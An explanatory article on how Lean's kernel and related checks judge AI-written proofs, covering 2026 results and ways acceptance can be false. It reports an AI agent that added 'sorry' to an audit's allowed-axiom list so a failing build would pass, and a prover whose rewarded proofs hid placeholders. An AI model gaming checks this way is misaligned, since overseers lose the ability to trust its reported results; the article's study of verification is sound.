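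The formula also assumes that p is the same for every problem. Suppose p is 0.002 for half of the problems and 0 for the rest. The average is again 0.001, so the formula gives 99.3%. But the loop solves nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the yield is about 50%. Using an average p can overestimate the yield but never underestimate it, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others suggests that real problems often divide this way.

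Attempts on a single problem can be correlated too. If every draft follows the same mistaken plan, 5,000 drafts may be little more likely to succeed than one. Correlation can also help when a model reads the error message from its last attempt, because its chance of success may then rise with each round.

### Why no budget guarantees a proof

In principle, a program could find proofs without a language model by listing every possible text in order of length, giving each one to the kernel, and stopping at the first one the kernel accepts. This search involves no randomness and would eventually find a proof of any provable statement.

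Trying every text would take too long, even for a short proof. The proof above that 0 + n = n has more than 70 characters, and an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10¹⁴⁰ texts of 70 characters, far too many for any computer to try.

A program also cannot always tell in advance whether the search will end. Suppose a program could decide, for every statement, whether Lean can prove it. Take any computer program M and the statement "M eventually stops". If M stops, Lean can prove the statement by following the run step by step. If M runs forever, the statement is false, so Lean cannot prove it, assuming Lean is sound. The deciding program could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

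It follows that no program can compute from a statement alone how much searching is enough to find a proof if one exists. A program that could calculate an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof could try every text up to that length and decide whether the statement is provable, which no program can do for every statement. So for any program that calculates a limit from the statement, some short statements have shortest proofs that exceed it.

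Other statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot settle it if those axioms are consistent. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but it also leaves some statements unsettled. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) shows that Lean can prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers as ZFC plus infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. If that version of set theory cannot settle such a statement, searches for a Lean proof and a Lean disproof will both run forever.

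Replacing sampling with a deterministic search changes none of this. At a positive temperature, with no truncation and no limit on length, a model gives every text some probability, so repeated sampling also finds a proof of any provable theorem with probability 1 if it never stops. A deterministic search can avoid trying the same draft twice, and a good model can try promising drafts first, but neither guarantees a proof by a given deadline.

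### Ways to raise the chance of success

Because the number of attempts is limited in practice, most research focuses on raising p. In the simplest method, whole-proof generation, the model writes a complete proof and submits it. A single wrong lemma name can make the proof assistant reject an otherwise correct proof.

Tree search works in smaller steps. The model proposes several possible next tactics, Lean runs each one and shows what remains to prove, and the program continues from the states that look most promising. Invalid steps fail at once, so the search doesn't build on them. But a valid step may still not lead to a proof, and Lean doesn't show when this is the case. The program therefore has to estimate how close each state is to a finished proof, and the estimate can be wrong.

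Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of search with reinforcement learning, using whether Lean accepted a proof as the reward. In 2024, it and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though some problems took days. By the 2025 Olympiad, most systems had moved to writing proofs in ordinary language, according to *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

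Error messages can guide a model with less computation. The model can read the message and fix the fault instead of discarding the failed draft, as in the example of 0 + n. Liu and colleagues describe Seed-Prover, which revises its proofs this way and keeps the lemmas it has already proved. It solved more than half of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition.

A model can also write an informal proof first and then translate it into Lean. *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 undergraduate-level problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Writing the informal proof first roughly doubled the share of problems the models solved under strict grading. The comparison rests on only 63 attempts per approach, but the result fits what one would expect from models trained on far more ordinary mathematics than Lean.

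Experiments by Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Many competition problems ask for an answer, such as "find all x", but most benchmarks include the answer in the formal statement, so the model only has to prove it. When Liu and colleagues removed the answers, leading language models found the right one more than 80% of the time on problems where formal provers succeeded less than 10% of the time. In their system, a general model finds the answer and checks its own reasoning, and then a specialized prover tries to prove the completed statement. The system proved 36 PutnamBench theorems. If the general model gets the answer wrong, the prover will usually receive a false statement, for which p is zero.

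The most powerful method is to divide the theorem into lemmas. Suppose that a proof needs ten lemmas and that a model proves each with probability 0.1 per attempt. A draft of the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.1¹⁰, so the model would need ten billion drafts on average. If it works on one lemma at a time and keeps every proof that Lean accepts, it needs 100 attempts on average, because Lean's check identifies the lemmas that are already proved. However, the model must first find lemmas that are true and that together imply the theorem.

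Recent systems combine several of these methods. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent breaks a problem into parts and proves them in words, another checks the arguments in Lean, and a third records what they have tried. In two months of use by the researchers and their collaborators, the system solved 11 problems, some of which had long been open.

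### FormalProofBench and the results of 2026

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest benchmark examples of the loop. It contains 200 problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, including 56 in real analysis and 34 in probability. Six experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and other people reviewed them. The researchers keep the problems private so that models cannot learn them in training.

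For each problem, a model gets the statement in words and in Lean and has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean code, read the errors and submit a final proof. The kernel then accepts or rejects the proof, always using the same version of Lean and the same snapshot of Mathlib. Submissions that add their own axioms fail automatically. The table gives some of the results, with the cost per accepted proof calculated from the other two columns.

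| Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Cost per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 33.5% | $1.34 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5% | $1.26 | $6.81 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0% | $0.89 | $5.24 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12.5% | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (non-thinking) | 8.0% | $0.12 | $1.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.0% | $0.10 | $2.50 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 differed by only three problems out of 200. GPT-5 Nano produced the cheapest proofs by far, but running it ten times might not match Opus, because Nano's p may be close to zero on the problems it failed. Opus took a little over an hour per problem on average. At Opus's price, the 5,000 attempts in the earlier example would cost about $6,700.

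Ravi and colleagues also looked at how the models used their tools. In weaker runs, models often repeatedly searched Mathlib for lemmas that do not exist, while stronger models began running code early. Across models, more frequent use of Lean correlated modestly with higher scores. GPT-5 did well with very few code runs. Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and did badly, so feedback evidently helps only when a model can act on it.

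All the models in the test date from late 2025, so their scores are little guide to the systems of a year later. In late November 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved. These are research theorems, well beyond any qualifying exam. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had recently proved it on paper.

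AI systems have also produced formal proofs of new theorems. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that each solution came with a Lean proof. None of the proofs contained a `sorry`, the placeholder that lets Lean users leave a step unproved. In October OpenAI released another 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of these papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena, and none of the three had Lean code.

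### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, eventually with Richard Taylor's help. The theorem was therefore not in doubt when Anthropic asked its model Claude to formalize it in August 2026, but no one had put the whole proof into a form a computer could check.

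Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group that includes researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me holds a network of formal statements, linked by the proofs that derive one from another. An agent can look up which statements still need proofs, work on one, and leave the result for others to use, without having to remember the whole project.

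Dozens of agents then finished the job in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, including failed attempts. People guided the agents only with occasional remarks about which part to tackle next.

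If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked any of them, the chance that all were right would be about one in 6.6 trillion. When Lean checks each one, a mistake requires another attempt but does not spread to the theorems that build on it.

The finished proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A program called a comparator confirmed that the proved theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument rather than the more modern proof that Buzzard is formalizing.

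Claude did not copy that argument line by line. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of the intermediate theorems with the papers they come from. Some were narrower than the originals and covered only Frey curves, the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat would produce. Asher found no mathematical error in this. The final theorem needs only the special case, and the kernel checks whether the steps imply the conclusion, not whether they match the literature.

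### The Unique Games Conjecture

In the Unique Games problem, a computer must choose values for many variables under constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from systems where hardly any can. OpenAI released a proof in October, with a formal version in Lean.

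In this case, the formal proof existed before anyone understood the argument. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by anyone yet. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction "alien craziness". A referee in her position would have needed months to reach a verdict, and might never have reached one. The kernel checks only the formal proof, so its result does not depend on how readable the paper is.

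However, there is less public record of checking than for Fermat. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists the conjecture among the results with a formalization and repeats OpenAI's warning that the papers are at different stages of verification. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote in Xena that for many of the results with Lean code, outsiders had not yet systematically compiled the code and compared the formal statements with the papers. He had no reason to think any of these checks would fail.

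### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, most of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, but Alpöge worked with the model through many rounds. His attempts to get a readable version from Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he published only the Lean code and a four-page note.

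This left outsiders with nothing to referee in the usual sense, so they checked the code. Within hours of the announcement, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the main theorems rest on the three standard axioms. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel again and exported the proof terms to a single file of about 62 gigabytes, so that other programs could check the proof without running the original code. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

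Meanwhile, the Lean and Mathlib communities made sure that the theorem was the right one. They wrote a short file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and relies only on Mathlib. Experts had already examined the Mathlib definition it uses. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. On 21 November, a day after the release, the communities declared full confidence in the proof.

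Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) repeated the main checks from the published files at the University of Waterloo and got the same results. He has also begun writing a human-readable account with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November, his draft had reached 265 pages but still assumed thirteen steps of the argument without proof.

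## Checking that the acceptance can be trusted

Few AI-written proofs get as much outside attention as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. Usually a reader has only a folder of Lean files and someone's assurance that they compile. On Xena, Buzzard lists four questions to ask about such a folder. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the same questions to the website's own 26 Lean files and turns the last two into tests that a computer can run.

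1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? To find out, list the axioms it uses.
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? To find out, see whether a second kernel agrees.

A reader who understands the mathematics has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The remaining checks are procedural and consist of compiling the code, listing the axioms and rechecking the proof with other kernels.

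How much of the procedure a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A proof can be malicious in this sense without any harmful intent, because a search that keeps whatever Lean accepts will keep tricks as well as valid proofs.

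### What a successful build leaves open

A build can succeed because it covers too little. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The first audit of the whole project found that its main file imported none of the translated modules, so a build that seemed to cover everything had compiled only that file. The audit also found 1,091 propositions that had been reduced to `True`, which Lean proves immediately. The team repaired both faults before relying on any later check.

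A build also succeeds when proofs are missing. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark made from unfinished proofs in real Lean projects, points out that a file containing the placeholder `sorry` compiles without error. Lean prints a warning, but the placeholder may be far from the theorem that depends on it:

```lean
theorem helper : 1 + 1 = 3 := by
  sorry

theorem headline : 1 + 1 = 3 := helper

#print axioms headline
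-- 'headline' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The proof of `headline` looks finished. However, Lean turns `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. If the theorem uses an axiom that the author added openly, that axiom appears in the same list, and the theorem can be trusted only as far as the axiom can.

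A finished proof normally uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a definition groups them into classes. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any nonempty type.

### An audit of 44 compiled proofs

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show how much a check can miss without the axiom list. They combined small provers with a tree search that makes a fixed number of attempts at each problem. A program compiled each draft and scanned it for `sorry`, and the search favoured branches whose drafts passed. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 128 attempts per problem, the search seemed to solve 44 of the 659 problems in PutnamBench.

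Vamshi and Yang then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had passed and recompiled it. Nineteen of the 44 depended on `sorryAx`. They also ran this check for a smaller budget and for plain sampling of whole proofs.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Passed the first check | Relied on `sorryAx` | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
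| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The developers of the prover had reported the cause a year earlier. One of Lean's tactics searches the library for a lemma that fits, and under certain conditions it left a placeholder in the proof without flagging it. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the placeholder is an axiom from which anything can be proved, and it recorded that the proof used this axiom. The surrounding program looked for flagged placeholders but did not check the kernel's record.

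Allowing more attempts made the problem worse. With plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts raised the number of apparent solutions by five but the number of real ones by only one. It is not clear that the search contributed, since at 128 attempts the false share was 43% with it and 44% without it. These results also don't show that the rate is typical of AI provers. The same audit found no such proofs from the two other provers in the study, and none from DeepSeek's prover on the three other benchmarks.

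### What an axiom audit can miss

An audit protects a project only if the prover cannot edit it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI formalization of a result from quantum complexity theory in which every build included an axiom audit. On 20 May 2026, the build failed because a theorem depended on an unfinished lemma. An agent assigned to repair the build added `sorry` to the audit's list of expected axioms to make the check pass. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the project restored the list and proved the lemma. It is safer to keep the list where the agent cannot write.

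Axiom lists also omit the theorem's own assumptions. A proof of "if A, then B" can use only the standard axioms and still establish little, because A may be the hard part, as *A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026) warns. Someone has to read the theorem's statement to notice this.

A theorem's list of axioms can change even when the theorem doesn't. When Artificial Wasteland reran its 26 files under Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems listed `Classical.choice` for the first time, because the new version proved a background fact differently. Two files no longer compiled. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the version of Lean to use, so a reader following the others could get different results from month to month. *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) avoids both problems. It specifies the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib,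 and its build inspects 6,709 declarations and fails if any of them uses an axiom beyond the three standard ones.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

The kernel computes by unfolding definitions, which is slow for large calculations. So Lean can also compile a calculation to machine code, run it and add an axiom that asserts the result. A proof that uses this method depends on Lean's compiler being correct. It also depends on the library functions that have both a definition for the logic and a faster replacement for compiled programs. If the two versions of a function ever disagree, it is possible to prove a contradiction in Lean, and from that any statement.

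*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch in a low-level Lean string function that the company found while testing an AI code-review tool with GPT-5.6. For the same input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string and its compiled version gave a non-empty one. The company used the mismatch to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's editor marked as checked. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the fault in about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

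The kernel worked correctly, and the output of `#print axioms` showed the trick by listing a fourth axiom with `native` in its name. Since Lean 4.29.0, the tactics involved add a separate axiom for each calculation done by compiled code, so a reader can see exactly which results a proof takes from it. Other kernels cannot repeat these calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so a second kernel can check a whole proof only if the proof avoids compiled code.

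### Rechecking in a separate process

Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics, so a hostile file could delete the user's documents, alter the memory where Lean stores its theorems, or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. To protect his files, Buzzard put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, before trying to compile it.

A file can also change what a statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that authors can override Lean's definition of the natural numbers or of basic operations on them, and then prove a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something different.

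One remedy is lean4checker, a tool that reads the stored proofs after the build and passes them through the kernel again, in a process where none of the file's tactics run. This catches theorems that a tactic added without the kernel checking them. The tool still depends on the stored files being correctly formatted, and a determined attacker could corrupt them.

The comparator that Anthropic used for Fermat goes further. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, credits it to Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. At the end of 2025 Rute still called it a beta version at best. It has since become the method that Lean's manual recommends for any proof that might be malicious, and it works in three stages:

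1. The user writes a short challenge file, which contains the statement of the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Everything this file imports must be trustworthy.
2. Comparator builds the submitted solution inside a sandbox and exports the theorem and its proof as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and all the definitions behind it match those in the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it.

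A bug fixed on 22 July 2026 shows why the separation is useful. Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, according to the release notes for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for its acceptance to be reliable. With comparator, it still includes Lean's logic, the challenge file, the sandbox and comparator itself. The tool's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, also lists the operating system and the hardware. The trusted base also includes the kernels, at least one of which must reject a bad proof.

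### The Collatz "disproof"

Within a week, a proof about the Collatz conjecture appeared that no sandbox could stop. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel that later checked the Riemann proof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a small proof of `False`, the statement that has no proof in a sound system, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference,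 2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the false acceptance to two unrelated mistakes. To handle a complicated kind of data type, Lean's kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. Some arguments vanished in the simpler version, and the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check those arguments, but it failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. The "disproof" placed an expression with a bad name in an argument that Lean's kernel did not check.

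Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. A user with an up-to-date nanoda would have seen the proof fail. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggests another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

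Ordinary Lean commands could not trigger the kernel bug, because the part of Lean that reads a user's text checks the relevant arguments. The proof had to pass its definition directly to the kernel. Some people proposed forbidding this, but de Moura rejects the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's stored files by hand, so the kernel has to detect a bad definition wherever it comes from.

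Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon used an AI system that specializes in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which Lean's developers fixed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries in Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

Breitner also writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. DeepSeek's prover is a near exception, because it produced placeholder proofs that nobody had asked for. But the bug involved was outside the kernel, and the prover probably learned to do this in training, where it was rewarded for proofs that compiled.

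### One small kernel or several large ones

Paulson wrote about the Collatz case two days after Gopinathan's report and blamed the size of Lean's kernel. Lean and Rocq both build general data types into the kernel, and Rocq also builds in recursive functions and pattern matching. A mistake in any of this code can let a false theorem through. Several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from pattern matching that involved recursive functions.

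In Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4, the kernel contains only a few basic principles. Their developers construct data types and recursive functions from these principles and prove that the constructions behave as intended. This is tedious, but a mistake makes a proof fail and cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson advises anyone whose main concern is soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, or better still Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that a small kernel does not guarantee soundness, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

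Paulson is also unimpressed by independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda also accepted the invalid proof. But on 1 August de Moura published evidence that nanoda had caught all the further bugs found in Selsam's search.

The two claims are compatible, because Paulson was asking about false proofs that had turned up in use, while Selsam's came from a deliberate search. That search was also a fairly easy test for nanoda, because it looked for mistakes in the official kernel, and there is no particular reason to expect the same mistakes in a program that someone else wrote in another language. Kumar's proof, however, had to get past both kernels. De Moura's evidence therefore supports using a second kernel against accidental errors much more than against proofs that someone has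 built to get past two kernels at once.

Paulson's point about size is harder to answer, because the Collatz bug was in the sort of code he wants to keep out of kernels. Lean's developers seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they are simplifying the logic a kernel has to implement. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones, with proofs that the constructions behave correctly.

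### Why two failure rates do not multiply

Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the false proofs that reach it, and a second kernel does the same. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only one false proof in 100 million gets past both. The correct formula is

> P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts | first accepts),

and the last factor can be much larger than one in 10,000.

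Two kernels can accept the same false proof because they share code. The checker lean4lean handles data types with a port of the official kernel's code, so it had the Collatz bug too. If each kernel accepts one false proof in 10,000, and a fifth of the first kernel's failures come from code that the second has copied, then at least one false proof in 50,000 gets past both. That is 2,000 times the rate given by multiplying the two kernels' failure rates. Developers who work separately can also misread the same rule in the same way. Running one kernel twice doesn't help, because it gives the same result each time.

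The rates also depend on how the proofs were produced. Someone who knows of a flaw in each kernel can build a single proof that exploits both, as the Collatz "disproof" did. Both kernels will always accept that proof, however rarely ordinary proofs would trigger either flaw.

A search can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Imagine a model that tries to prove a false statement, with a chance of one in 100 million per draft of fooling both kernels. After 30 million drafts, the chance that at least one has got through is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^30,000,000, or about 26%. Since the statement is false, any acceptance is a false acceptance. (These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and they would change with every bug fix and every new model.)

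It helps to keep one kernel out of the search. If the search receives feedback only from the official kernel and the user runs nanoda once at the end, nothing in the search favours proofs that happen to fool nanoda. A model could still exploit a nanoda bug described in its training data, so the user also needs the latest version of nanoda.

### Verified kernels

A kernel is itself a program, and programs can be proved correct. In October 2026 Lean began shipping con-leche, a kernel with such a proof. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

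The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which each type becomes a set and each object of that type becomes an element of the set. A proof in Lean is an object of its statement's type, so a statement with a proof becomes a set with at least one element. A proof of "if P then Q" becomes a function from the set for P to the set for Q. The statement `False` becomes the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

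Breitner first asked Claude, on 30 July, for a checker that would justify every step in a simpler logic of sets while it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the justifications made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. Con-leche needs no such justifications, because one proof covers every run of the checking program. According to de Moura, it checks Mathlib with about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and takes around 100 seconds on eight threads.

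The guarantee still rests on assumptions that the proof doesn't cover, including that Lean's compiler correctly turns con-leche into machine code and that Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers, works. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports a memory bug that an AI-assisted search found in the runtime in April 2026.

A sister kernel, con-ron, reduces this risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a bad proof, but con-ron uses Rust's compiler and runtime, which are very unlikely to have the same fault. The two kernels share their algorithm on purpose, because that is the part the proof covers.

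Trusting con-leche also means assuming that its own correctness proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, whose bugs prompted the work, checked that proof. The kernel would have accepted an invalid proof only if it had another bug and the proof triggered it, by accident or otherwise. That is much less likely than the kernel having a bug somewhere. Con-leche could check its own correctness proof, but this would add little, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof about itself. An independently developed kernel, such as nanoda, is a better choice.

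Lean4lean may soon be a third verified kernel. Its author, Mario Carneiro, has been working on the proof for years, and Breitner mentions rumours that AI has finished the theoretical part. De Moura notes that anyone who completed the proof for data types would have encountered the Collatz bug, because the proof would have failed there.

### Relative consistency

Con-leche's proof also assumes that the set theory behind its models is consistent, meaning that its axioms do not lead to a contradiction. Further work cannot remove every assumption of this kind. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

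The argument starts from a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

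Mathematicians therefore prove relative consistency, meaning that if one system is consistent, so is another. Con-leche's proof is of this kind. Lean is about as strong as the standard axioms of set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, so the set theory in the proof has to be roughly that strong too. Proving this theory consistent would require an even stronger theory, whose consistency would be open to the same question.

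A system's proof of its own consistency would not be a reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. The reason to trust the standard axioms of set theory is that mathematicians have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction. A contradiction would threaten proofs on paper as well as proofs in Lean. The consistency of these axioms is probably the part of the trusted base that should worry a user least.

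### Hardware faults and the cost of rechecking

A stray error in a processor or memory chip can also turn a rejection into an acceptance. These errors occur at random, so if one run in a million wrongly accepts a proof for this reason, two runs on different machines will both do so about once in a trillion. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own computers, which almost rules out a random hardware error. But they all ran the same kernel, so their agreement is no evidence against a kernel bug. It also would not reveal a design flaw shared by every processor of one model.

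Rechecking has become harder because AI systems write so much code. De Moura puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines and the AI-generated library Tau Ceti at over 3 million. He puts Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at over 13 million lines and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem at over 50 million. Lean users are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, 13 million lines would take about 9 minutes to check on eight threads, and a billion lines about 11 hours. These are rough estimates, because some lines take much more work to check than others. Storage and memory are the greater difficulty. If exported proof terms take as much space per line as the Riemann proof's, a billion lines would fill about 3.6 terabytes, and an outside kernel currently has to recheck the whole export after every change. De Moura writes that this approach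 does not scale to such developments. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on checkers that recheck only the parts of a library that have changed.

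## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

A proof can pass every check described so far and still prove the wrong theorem. On Xena, Buzzard shows how easily this can begin, with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem along these lines:

```lean
def FermatLast : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, ¬ (a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n)
```

In words, the formal statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

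A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal claim it stands for. No kernel can check this, because the informal claim is not part of its input. Two people might write Buzzard's lines, one as an attempt to state Fermat's theorem and the other as an exercise for students to refute. Only the first has made a mistake, but their files are identical, so every kernel treats them the same way. Comparator doesn't help either, because the challenge file may contain the same mistake.

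Buzzard's false statement does limited harm, since a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. The user wastes time on a hopeless search and may eventually notice the counterexample. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to require positive numbers, but writes "for some n" where the theorem has "for every n":

```lean
theorem too_easy (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
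    ∃ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem might mistakenly say that for any positive integers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for some n greater than 2, rather than for every such n. The mistaken version has a short proof. If c is no larger than a or b, then aⁿ + bⁿ is always greater than cⁿ. If c is larger than both, cⁿ exceeds the sum once n is large enough. A model would soon find this argument, every kernel would accept it, and the axiom list would look normal. Taking the result for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be a false acceptance.

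Real mistakes can be just as small. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open and solved problems stated in Lean. Under an early definition in the collection, a polynomial had odd coefficients if every one of its coefficients was odd. As *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains, a polynomial in Lean also has coefficients for powers above its degree, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim that all such polynomials have some property was automatically true.

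### How much there is to read

Buzzard would expect any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the error in his two lines. Checking a statement takes much more work when Mathlib lacks the concepts it uses, because someone has to define them and a reader has to check each definition and any others it depends on. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

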